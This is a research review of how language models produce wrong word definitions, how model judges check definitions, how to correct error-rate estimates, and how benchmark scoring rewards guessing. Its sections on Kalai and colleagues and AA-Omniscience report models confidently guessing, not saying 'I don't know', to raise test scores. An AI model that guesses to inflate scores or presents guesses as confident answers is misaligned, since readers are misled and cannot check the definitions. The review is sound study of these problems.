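A user doesn't know in advance whether a model has the right answer. Kim and colleagues, who had audited how researchers define hallucination, estimated how often a different prompt would bring out the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on general-knowledge questions, with 30 rewordings of each question and five settings for choosing tokens. In one version of the test they asked only for an answer, and in the other they also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

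The table divides the questions that a model first got wrong, using ten rewordings of each.

| Instructions | Some version gave the right answer | No version was right, but at least one expressed doubt | Every version was confidently wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Allowing the models to say "I don't know" had a large effect on the errors that no rewording corrected, and it seems an easy and useful addition to a prompt. But one doubtful reply was enough to move a question into the middle column, so someone who asked only once could still have received a confident wrong answer to many of those questions.

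A question counted towards the first column if the model answered at least one version of it correctly. For the median question of this kind, Gemma answered about 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama about 13%. Asking again in different words would therefore usually produce another wrong answer. If the answer did change, the user would still have to find out which one was right.

### Words that a model can't find without a hint

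A model may have the relevant knowledge even if it makes the same error however the question is worded. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary vocabulary in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six open-weight models definitions and asked for the words, the reverse of a definition test, using 1,503 English items and 903 Chinese ones.

The models had 21 attempts at each item. Depending on the model, they failed every time on 15% to 29% of the English items and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. For example, when given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the researchers added that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 further attempts.

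The same hint worked for many other words. The table shows how often the models found a word they had missed in all 21 attempts.

| What the model received | English | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same question again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Some definitions fit several words, so the letter hint might have helped only by indicating which valid answer the researchers wanted. To check, three people reviewed the English failures and judged by majority vote that 330 of 640 items had a single answer. The hint still raised the success rate on those items by 50.5 percentage points.

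How the hint works is less clear. It may help the model retrieve a word it has already linked to the definition, or it may narrow a search through all the words it knows. In both cases the model must have learned the word, because it almost never produced invented words when given their first letters.

The models also had to define each word when shown it. The four models whose definitions the researchers judged had roughly 1,290 English failures in total. In 812 of these (63%), the model could both pick the word from four closely related options and define it correctly. Knowing a word therefore involves more than one ability, and a model that fails in one direction may succeed in the other.

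Someone who wants a definition can't supply the first letter of a meaning. Asking the model to reason step by step is more practical, and it raised the success rate by 31 points in English but only 6 in Chinese. The experiment did not test whether this also helps a model go from a word to its meaning.

### Choosing a repair

Kim and colleagues also compared 14 published methods for finding or correcting false answers. Seven of them rely on measures of uncertainty. When the models had to answer, these seven corrected an average of 29.5% of the errors they detected that rewording could also fix, but only 3.9% of those it could not. Methods that gave the model an outside source corrected about 20% of the errors that rewording could not fix, far more than the other methods did.

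Most of those errors remain even when the model is given a source, possibly because the source doesn't always contain the missing fact. An entry for the exact word should help more than a page that only mentions it, such as the articles on black swans that Google attached to its explanation of an invented saying.

Measurements of a model were a better guide than its own statements to when it should decline or look something up. Xia and colleagues let models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, but these reports didn't distinguish words the models could recognise from words they couldn't. The models' stated confidence that they would recognise a word predicted whether they could produce it no better than chance. Signals computed from the models had AUROC values from 0.52 to 0.84. The best results came from comparing 20 answers and from the probability a model assigned to its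 own answer being correct.

Those signals may partly reflect how hard a word is in general. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failures better than any classifier that read that model's hidden state. Such signals would still help a company decide when its chatbot should consult a dictionary. A person reading a single answer can't see the signals and has to look the word up to know whether the definition is right.

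## Using a model to check definitions: a test on a software engineering standard

Looking up one word takes about a minute, so anyone with tens of thousands of model-written definitions needs a faster way to find the wrong ones, such as having another model check them. When researchers tried this on Spanish definitions in 2024, ChatGPT agreed with a language expert too rarely to be trusted with a whole dictionary.

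In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models. They took their definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard with 5,381 definitions of software engineering terms. Most models caught the subtly falsified definitions but also rejected most of the true ones. The researchers had expected models to accept nearly all the true definitions and miss many of the falsified ones.

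### How the researchers made false definitions

A program made the false versions, where possible by deleting a single qualifying phrase. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" and how the network is trained. The program deleted "of a neural network", so the definition no longer specified what the structure belonged to.

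When a deletion didn't work, the program swapped key words for related ones. The standard defines an ontology as the "logical structure of the terms used to describe a domain of knowledge". The false version began "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". The program picked replacements whose embeddings were moderately similar to the original word's, because very similar words were often synonyms and very different words made the error obvious. It also swapped fixed pairs, such as "source" and "target".

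This produced 2,678 definitions with a deletion and 1,940 with swapped words. Neither method worked on the other 763, some of which were too short, so the researchers left them out. The final test had 4,618 true definitions and a false version of each.

### What the models accepted and rejected

Five models took the test, GPT-5.2 both with and without reasoning before it answered. Their makers have since released newer ones.

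| Model | True definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Deletions rejected | Swaps rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 48.4% | 83.2% | 37.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 98.3% | 32.2 points |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 29.3 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 96.0% | 22.5 points |
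| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 89.6% | 95.5% | 14.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 12.5 points |

The last column shows how much more often a model rejected false definitions than true ones. A model that rejected everything would catch every false definition and score 0 in this column. GPT-5.2 without reasoning came fairly close to this, rejecting 96.2% of the false definitions and 83.7% of the true ones. Opus 4.6 was too lenient and accepted 37% of the false definitions, but it distinguished true definitions from false ones better than the other models.

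Ejaz and colleagues also read samples of the models' explanations. For every model except GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 86% to 98% of the sampled rejections of true definitions relied on a misreading or an invented requirement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning mostly made coherent criticisms but applied too strict a standard. Opus tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting false definitions. In 62% of the sampled cases where it did so, it touched on the problem and then explained it away.

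### A definition without its term

The prompt printed in the paper asks "Is this technical definition correct?" and then gives the definition. It has no place for the term.

This is a serious limitation, because a definition is only right or wrong for a particular term. "A basin for washing one's face" is a good definition of "washbasin" but the wrong one for "lavacaras". If someone swapped the standard's definitions of "verification" and "validation", the models would receive the same prompts. The test therefore can't show whether a model would detect that a well-written definition belongs to a different word.

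The missing term may also explain why the model rejected some true definitions. A model given only a definition has to infer the term, and if it infers the wrong one, a true definition will look faulty. The researchers classed explanations based on the wrong concept as bad, but they don't report how many of these there were. They tried only one prompt, and naming the term in it might change the results considerably.

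### Whether every deletion made a definition wrong

The program checked that the shortened definitions were grammatical and not too short. The paper does not report that a person checked whether each one had become false, and some seem acceptable.

Standby redundancy, for example, is the use of backup parts that stay idle until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Without the last four words, the definition is less exact but still describes standby redundancy. Opus and GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened version, and GPT-5.2 supplied the missing detail in its explanation. Ejaz and colleagues count this as a failure to notice the gap, though they also write that nothing in the shortened definitions is technically wrong. A dictionary editor might well print the shorter version. Many of the shortened definitions would probably count as partly right under the three-way marking in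 the Korean test KoAGE.

Opus may be less lenient than it looks. On swapped words alone, it rejected false definitions 58 percentage points more often than true ones, compared with 36 points for Gemini, the next best model. On deletions alone, Opus did slightly worse than Gemini and GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But if many of the deletions left acceptable definitions, Opus was right to accept them.

The swaps are clearer errors, but they don't resemble the mistakes that chatbots make. The washbasin definition of "lavacaras" reads naturally, but "a domain of aspects" reads oddly, so a model can reject it without knowing what an ontology is.

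### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a much better judge would raise many false alarms if most of the definitions were right. As an invented example, suppose 5% of 90,000 definitions are wrong, and a judge flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong definitions | 4,050 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Good definitions | 8,550 | 76,950 | 85,500 |
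| Total | 12,600 | 77,400 | 90,000 |

Only 4,050 of the 12,600 flagged definitions (32%) are wrong, and the judge misses another 450 errors. Deleting every flagged definition would lose 8,550 good ones, so such a judge should not decide what to delete. It can still help experts choose what to read. At one definition a minute, they would find nine in ten errors in 210 hours by reading only the flagged definitions, compared with 1,500 hours to read everything.

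If the models performed at the rates from the software test, the results for the same vocabulary would be much worse. Opus would flag about 24,600 definitions, only 12% of which would actually be wrong, and would miss 1,665 errors. GPT-5.2 without reasoning would flag about 75,900, only 5.7% of which would be wrong, so reading them would be hardly better than reading definitions at random.

*OpenGloss* (Bommarito, 2025) describes a real case on this scale. A small OpenAI model wrote a dictionary with about 537,000 senses for 150,000 English words and phrases, in under a week and for less than $1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked 1,000 random entries and flagged 688. Many of the flags concerned links between words or the deliberate inclusion of forms such as "running". But Claude also found fault with the definitions in 376 entries, which would correspond to about 56,000 entries in the whole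 dictionary.

Bommarito thinks many of the flags on links between words came from overly strict standards, and lists having experts mark 100 to 200 entries as future work. Without that marking, we can't tell whether 30 or 300 of those 376 entries are bad. The judge also checked whether definitions were clear and complete, so a justified flag doesn't always mean the model got the meaning wrong.

### Correcting the error rate for the judge's mistakes

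If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can work back from its flags to the true error rate. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong definitions, $s$ the share of wrong definitions that the judge flags, and $c$ the share of good definitions that it passes. The share of all definitions that it flags is then

$$f = s\,e + (1-c)(1-e)$$

and solving for $e$ gives

$$e=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

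In the example, $f$ is 12,600/90,000, or 0.14, so $e = (0.14+0.9-1)/(0.9+0.9-1) = 0.05$, the correct 5%. Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. Without it, the share of definitions flagged overstates a low error rate and understates a high one. For the judge in the example, that share equals the error rate only when half the definitions are wrong.

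The result depends heavily on $c$, because a good vocabulary has many more good definitions than wrong ones. The same flags would imply an error rate of 7.3% if the judge passed 92% of good definitions instead of 90%, and 2.6% if it passed 88%. Experts would have to mark about 860 good definitions to measure $c$ to within two percentage points.

Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable when $s+c-1$ is small. This quantity is the last column of the software table, written as a fraction. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning it is 0.125, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share of flags would shift the estimate by eight points.

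Fiedler also found that a judge's reliability depends on which model's answers it marks. On biology questions, $s+c-1$ for the judge Gemma 4 31B was 0.53 when it marked one model's answers and 0.18 when it marked another's. Applying the rates measured on one model to the other could make the better model look clearly worse. We therefore can't use the rates from the software standard to predict how well the same judges would do on a Spanish dictionary.

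### Matching against a dictionary entry

The correction estimates how many definitions are wrong, but not which ones. When a good dictionary covers the words, the best way to find the wrong definitions is to show the judge the dictionary's entries. In *Towards Automated Lexicography*, GPT-5.5 used such entries to mark the Japanese definitions, and it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

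Its instructions allowed for differences in how dictionaries divide meanings. For example, one learner's dictionary gives a single sense for "money" where another gives several. Automatic scores that count shared words can't account for these differences, and *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) notes that such scores can rise even when the sense is wrong.

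A model that judges answers against a reference answer may still be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model marked answers to legal questions against official ones. It rejected 15% of the answers that human markers accepted, sometimes because the answers left out detail, but accepted only 3% of those that the humans rejected. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, whereas most models in the software test were too strict. Anyone using a model as a judge therefore has to measure, for each task, whether it is too strict or too lenient.

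This method can't check words that the dictionary leaves out, and it repeats any mistakes in the entries. The judge may also ignore the entry. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. A judge that had learned that "lavacaras" means a washbasin might accept that meaning even with the academy's entry in its prompt.

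### Asking for the word back

For a word with no entry, a program can give a model the definition alone and ask which word it defines. If the definition is "a basin for washing one's face", the model should answer "lavabo", the usual Spanish word for a washbasin. The mismatch with "lavacaras", the word being defined, would reveal the error.

The check fails if the second model makes the same mistake and answers "lavacaras". The question should also be asked in a new conversation, because a model may copy a pairing it has just seen. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-70B at first repeated a misleading pairing of word and description from its prompt. It moved towards the right word only as the researchers added correct examples of other words.

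False alarms are a bigger problem. A model given the correct definition, "flatterer", could reasonably answer "adulador", a synonym of the word being checked. Models also often fail to find any word that fits a definition. In Xia and colleagues' test, they failed on at least 15% of the English items. At that rate, this check would wrongly flag at least 12,800 of the 85,500 correct definitions in the example.

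### Comparing the definition with use

Another check is to compare the definition with the model's own use of the word. The two often conflicted in the Spanish tests, but the definition may be correct even when they conflict.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why such checks work better on people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those out. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model's mistakes may not follow any such pattern, so we can infer little about its definition from one bad sentence.

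A better check is to compare the definition with sentences people wrote. If a character in a novel calls someone a "lavacaras", the word can't mean a washbasin there. This check misses wrong meanings that happen to fit the sentence, such as "today's leg workout" for the Korean word "ohaun". It also requires examples, which may be hard to find for the rarest words.

### Comparing several models

When two models define a word differently, either one of them is wrong or the word has more than one sense. The comparison misses any error that both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

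$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of the 4,500 wrong definitions in the example. They would both miss the same 45 if their errors were unrelated, and about 167 if the correlation were 0.3.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their answers. They also trained simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a statement was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another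 type of classifier that share rose slightly.

Asking each model about a claim and its opposite catches some shared errors, because a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes this test. With definitions, the two claims would have to be "this word means X" and "this word does not mean X", because a word can have two different meanings and accepting both isn't a contradiction.

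Adding more models helps less when they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as $9/(1+8\times0.39)\approx2.2$ independent ones. Even when all nine models agreed, their answer matched the majority answer of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time.

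A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors. Asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking several, because it often repeats its mistakes.

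### Marking a sample by hand

Experts can estimate the error rate without relying on any model by checking a random sample of definitions. But they will find only the errors in that sample, so this method can't correct a whole vocabulary.

Experts also disagree, especially about partly right definitions. In *Towards Automated Lexicography*, four annotators received written criteria and feedback on their first 15 words. The researchers still left out the annotator whose scores agreed least with the others'. Having two people mark some of the same definitions shows how far to trust the marks.

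### A procedure for a whole vocabulary

These methods miss different things, so it makes sense to use the automatic ones to decide what experts should read. For the 90,000 definitions in the example, the work could go as follows:

1. Let the model answer "I don't know" when it writes the definitions, and count those answers separately.
2. Give a judge from another company the word, the definition and every sense in the dictionary's entry. Ask whether the definition matches a sense fully, partly or not at all. Don't ask which definition is better, because the judge in the Polish study favoured the models' versions more than people did. Flag everything short of a full match.
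3. For words without an entry, ask another model for the word back in a new conversation, and compare the definition with sentences that people wrote. Flag definitions that fail both checks, and any for which no sentences exist.
4. Have experts mark random samples of the flagged and the unflagged definitions, without telling them which are which.
5. Estimate the error rate from the two samples.
6. Have experts read the remaining flagged definitions, starting with those that a second judge also flags.

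Step 5 doesn't require the judge's error rates. If $a$ is the share of wrong definitions in the flagged sample and $b$ the share in the unflagged sample, then

$$e = f a + (1-f)\,b$$

With the invented judge, this gives $0.14\times0.32+0.86\times0.006\approx0.05$.

The sample of unflagged definitions has to be large because so few of them are wrong. If experts marked 1,000 and found 6 wrong, the Wilson formula would give a range of about 210 to 1,010 missed errors among all the unflagged definitions. Marking the sample would take about 17 hours. With the 210 hours for the flagged definitions, the total would be less than a sixth of the time needed to read everything. About 450 errors would remain, or 0.5% of the vocabulary.

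If either the model that writes the definitions or the judge changes, experts should mark new samples, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

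## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

A model can avoid giving a wrong definition by answering "I don't know", but models often guess even when told not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing.

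### Tests that give no credit for declining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for declining, so a guess can't lower the score and will sometimes raise it. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam. Students also learn outside school that bluffing can embarrass them, but developers judge models mainly by tests like these.

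The researchers looked at ten widely used tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but under its criteria "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. In four of the ten tests, language models mark the answers and may occasionally accept a wrong guess, which makes guessing slightly more attractive.

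The Korean and Chinese tests of new words follow the same pattern, so a developer who used those scores to choose between two versions of a model would tend to pick the one that guesses more.

### When an answer is worth giving

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a model's best definition of a word has a probability $p$ of being right, and a wrong definition costs $k$ points. The expected score for answering is $p - k(1-p)$, and declining scores 0. Answering therefore pays only if

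$$p-k(1-p)>0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, $k$ is 0 and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. To make answering worthwhile only when that chance is above a chosen threshold $t$, we set $k/(1+k)=t$, which gives a penalty of $k=t/(1-t)$.

The table applies this to a word whose meaning the model is 40% sure of.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
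|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Decline |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The model should decline to answer in this example with either penalty.

The rule doesn't eliminate wrong definitions. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure of a meaning should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. One in five such definitions will be wrong.

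Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, as some exams for people have done, including earlier versions of the SAT, an American college admissions test. One model can then adapt to every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that guesses less will do best at some thresholds and one that guesses more will do best at others, so developers could keep arguing about which penalty is fair. The researchers also want these penalties in the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of false statements would have little influence alongside many others that reward guessing.

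### Guess rates of current models

One widely followed test, *AA-Omniscience*, already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

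A model judge sorts the answers into right ($R$), partly right ($P$), wrong ($W$) and declined ($D$). For example, if the right answer is 24.8, then "25" is partly right. The guess rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is

$$\frac{W}{P+W+D}$$

The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

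The next table shows the guess rates of six recent models. The two GPT-6.2 rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). For illustration, the last column applies the same rates to 20 words that a model can't define correctly.

| Model | Guess rate | Wrong definitions of 20 such words |
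|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 1 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the test covers facts, not dictionary meanings. Its answers are short and exact, such as dates, names and numbers. The parts of a rare word often suggest a meaning, while a question about a date may contain no clue, so a model could guess more often about words. It could also get more of them partly right, which would lower its guess rate.

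A guess rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its guess rate together imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. If we leave out partly right answers, about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate also doesn't show how sure the model was, because it includes confident mistakes as well as guesses and leaves out guesses that happened to be right.

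The rate also depends on the questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 15% on the previous version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra scored 51%, almost the same as on the current version. Figures from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

Other measures called "hallucination rate" can give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimates. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis, which counts only questions the model did not answer correctly.

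### What declining costs

A model can easily get a low guess rate by refusing to answer. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of 0% and a net score of 0. When Jackson and colleagues first ran the test in 2025, a net score of 0 would have placed fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above 0.

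A model that guesses less can also give fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, gives Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon the same net score of 46. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones, while Argon gave about 48 right and 2 wrong. A user would therefore get about 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones from Fable 5.1 than from Argon.

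Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The table shows what four models would score under different penalties. The scores for a penalty of 1 are published, and the rest are estimates from rounded figures.

| Model | Right answers (score with no penalty) | Wrong answers | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
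| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 leads when wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon leads at a penalty of 1 and narrowly at 3, and Argon leads at 9. These scores all come from one set of answers, so a model told in advance about a penalty of 9 might decline to answer more often and score better than it does in the table.

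We can't tell how many right answers Argon withheld, because the test doesn't include a forced guess after a model declines. Argon may know less than Fable 5.1. Carbon gave 10 more right answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones, so the trade-off isn't fixed. A model that knows more, or is better at recognising what it knows, can give more right answers without giving many more wrong ones.

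A high threshold can withhold many correct definitions. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of its definitions of 100 rare words, and 70 of them are correct. At a threshold of 0.75 it declines to give any of them, which prevents 30 wrong definitions but withholds 70 right ones. This is reasonable if the reader has a dictionary and will check it, but it poorly serves someone reading a text in a dialect with no dictionary.

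A model that says it does not know a word may also fail to give a definition that is incomplete but useful. EXAONE 4.0, the Korean model, most likely wrote "don't know" for nearly every difficult new word. It avoided wrong definitions that way, but it also gave none of the partly right ones that its predecessor sometimes gave.

Even a test that penalises wrong answers does little to encourage incomplete ones. In the net score, a partly right answer counts for zero, the same as declining. If the test included "lavacaras", the answer "an insult for a person" would score zero, although it would stop a learner from imagining a sink. A wrong guess may even lose a point when it is hedged, because the judge can mark a reply as "declined" only if it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that a model can also show doubt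 by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

### Training a model to decline

Training can make a model more willing to decline to answer, as chat training probably did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that several common training methods, including training on people's ratings of answers, have reduced false statements such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many people repeat those errors, so they differ from a wrong definition that a model makes up for a word it has hardly seen.

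According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and others found that further training on new information at first lowered a model's rate of false statements but later raised it. A developer who tried to fill the gaps in a chatbot's knowledge by training it on thousands of rare definitions might therefore make it less reliable on other words.

Training can also make a model's confidence estimates less accurate, and a model needs accurate estimates to decide when to decline a question. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. If it gave 70% to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them would be right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. If a model assigns 80% probability to answers that are right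 only 50% of the time, and the confidence required for answering is set anywhere between those two figures, the model will answer questions it should decline.

A model may learn to decline for the wrong reason, like the small Qwen model that seemed to react to recent dates instead of gaps in its knowledge. To help with vocabulary, training would have to reward a model for declining to define words when it can't define them correctly. Those words differ from model to model, so the developer would first have to test the model to find them.

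Newer models don't always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate is nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and Carbon's is seven points higher than Argon's. Carbon's extra guessing did little harm because its share of right answers also rose.

### Whether scoring is the main cause

Models make errors before developers train them to do well on tests, so wrong definitions can't begin with scoring. Kalai and colleagues study this earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that errors are likely even if the training text contains no mistakes, particularly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

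The number of facts that appear only once in a text indicates how many others it has missed. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future catches will probably be new species. The meaning of a dialect word such as "Aaweiderworschd" has to be learned separately, like a person's birthday, because its parts don't reveal that it means a pickled cucumber. But an estimate based on facts seen once would be too pessimistic for many words, because the meaning of some compounds can be worked out from their parts.

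An earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts a statement as false if it is absent from the source of the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model would be making a false statement if it correctly worked out the meaning of a new compound. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by allowing any set of plausible statements to count as errors.

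Kalai and colleagues use scoring to explain why confident errors remain after the later training that is supposed to remove them, not to explain all errors. They also reject the view that such errors are inevitable, because a program that answered only from a stored list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. For words, that program would be a dictionary, and it could not help with a word it did not list.

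The argument about scoring is convincing as mathematics, but it applies to a test-taker who knows the marking scheme and wants the highest score. The paper includes no experiment that trains two copies of a model under different marking schemes to see whether one guesses more. Developers probably favour versions with higher test scores, but it is not known how much of the guessing this explains.

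The guess rates also suggest that other causes matter, because they range from 4% to 59% in the table above even though developers compete on many of the same tests. A company can evidently produce a cautious model while most tests still reward guessing. But caution may also have helped Google. The overall ranking from Artificial Analysis includes its test that penalises wrong answers, and the firm attributes part of Argon's gain in that ranking to its lower hallucination rate. This fits the view that scoring influences developers, although it doesn't show why Google made Argon cautious.

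Penalising wrong answers in every kind of work would have drawbacks. In its announcement of the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that may fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a reader who is told that "lavacaras" means a sink can't test the definition that way.

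Penalties also can't prevent confident errors. If a model is 90% sure that "lavacaras" means a washbasin, it will give that definition at a threshold of 0.75. The same applies to words that a contract redefines, since a model given only one clause has no evidence that the usual meaning is wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Their theory doesn't count this as an error because nothing in the question shows what the user meant.

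To help separate guessing from misplaced confidence, researchers could ask a model to define the same rare words several times, with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Wrong definitions that disappeared as the threshold rose would be guesses that the model could have withheld. Those that remained at 0.9 would be high-confidence errors or signs that the model had not followed the instruction. Kalai and colleagues propose comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, but leave open whether existing models would adjust their answers as they should.

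## Whether readers notice a wrong definition

People usually look up a word because they don't know it, so they have little to compare a chatbot's answer with. Someone who already knows that "lavacaras" means a flatterer would see that "washbasin" is wrong, but would have no reason to ask. The sentence containing the word doesn't always help either. "Rachebutzer" means sour wine, but if a character in a Mainz story pours a guest a glass of it, brandy makes as much sense.

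A reader who gets a definition from a chatbot stops searching, whether the definition is right or wrong, while a reader who is told "I don't know this word" will probably search elsewhere. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle AI errors and points out that people who are busy with a task seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

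In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across false AI answers, and more than half of that group had recognised them mainly by their poor content. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had, and 18% said they hadn't. Some people in the last group may have missed false answers, because a well-written wrong definition doesn't look like poor content.

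### Fewer refusals, more plausible errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. Newer models, especially those trained to follow instructions, gave more right answers than their predecessors. They also avoided far fewer questions (GPT-4 avoided almost none), and much of the time gave wrong answers instead.

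When the early models avoided a question, they mostly produced text that wasn't an answer, and rarely admitted ignorance. Such text is no more helpful than a wrong answer, but a reader is much less likely to believe it.

The researchers then asked volunteers, most of them not experts, to judge whether models' answers were right. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, the volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers. They judged answers reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams.

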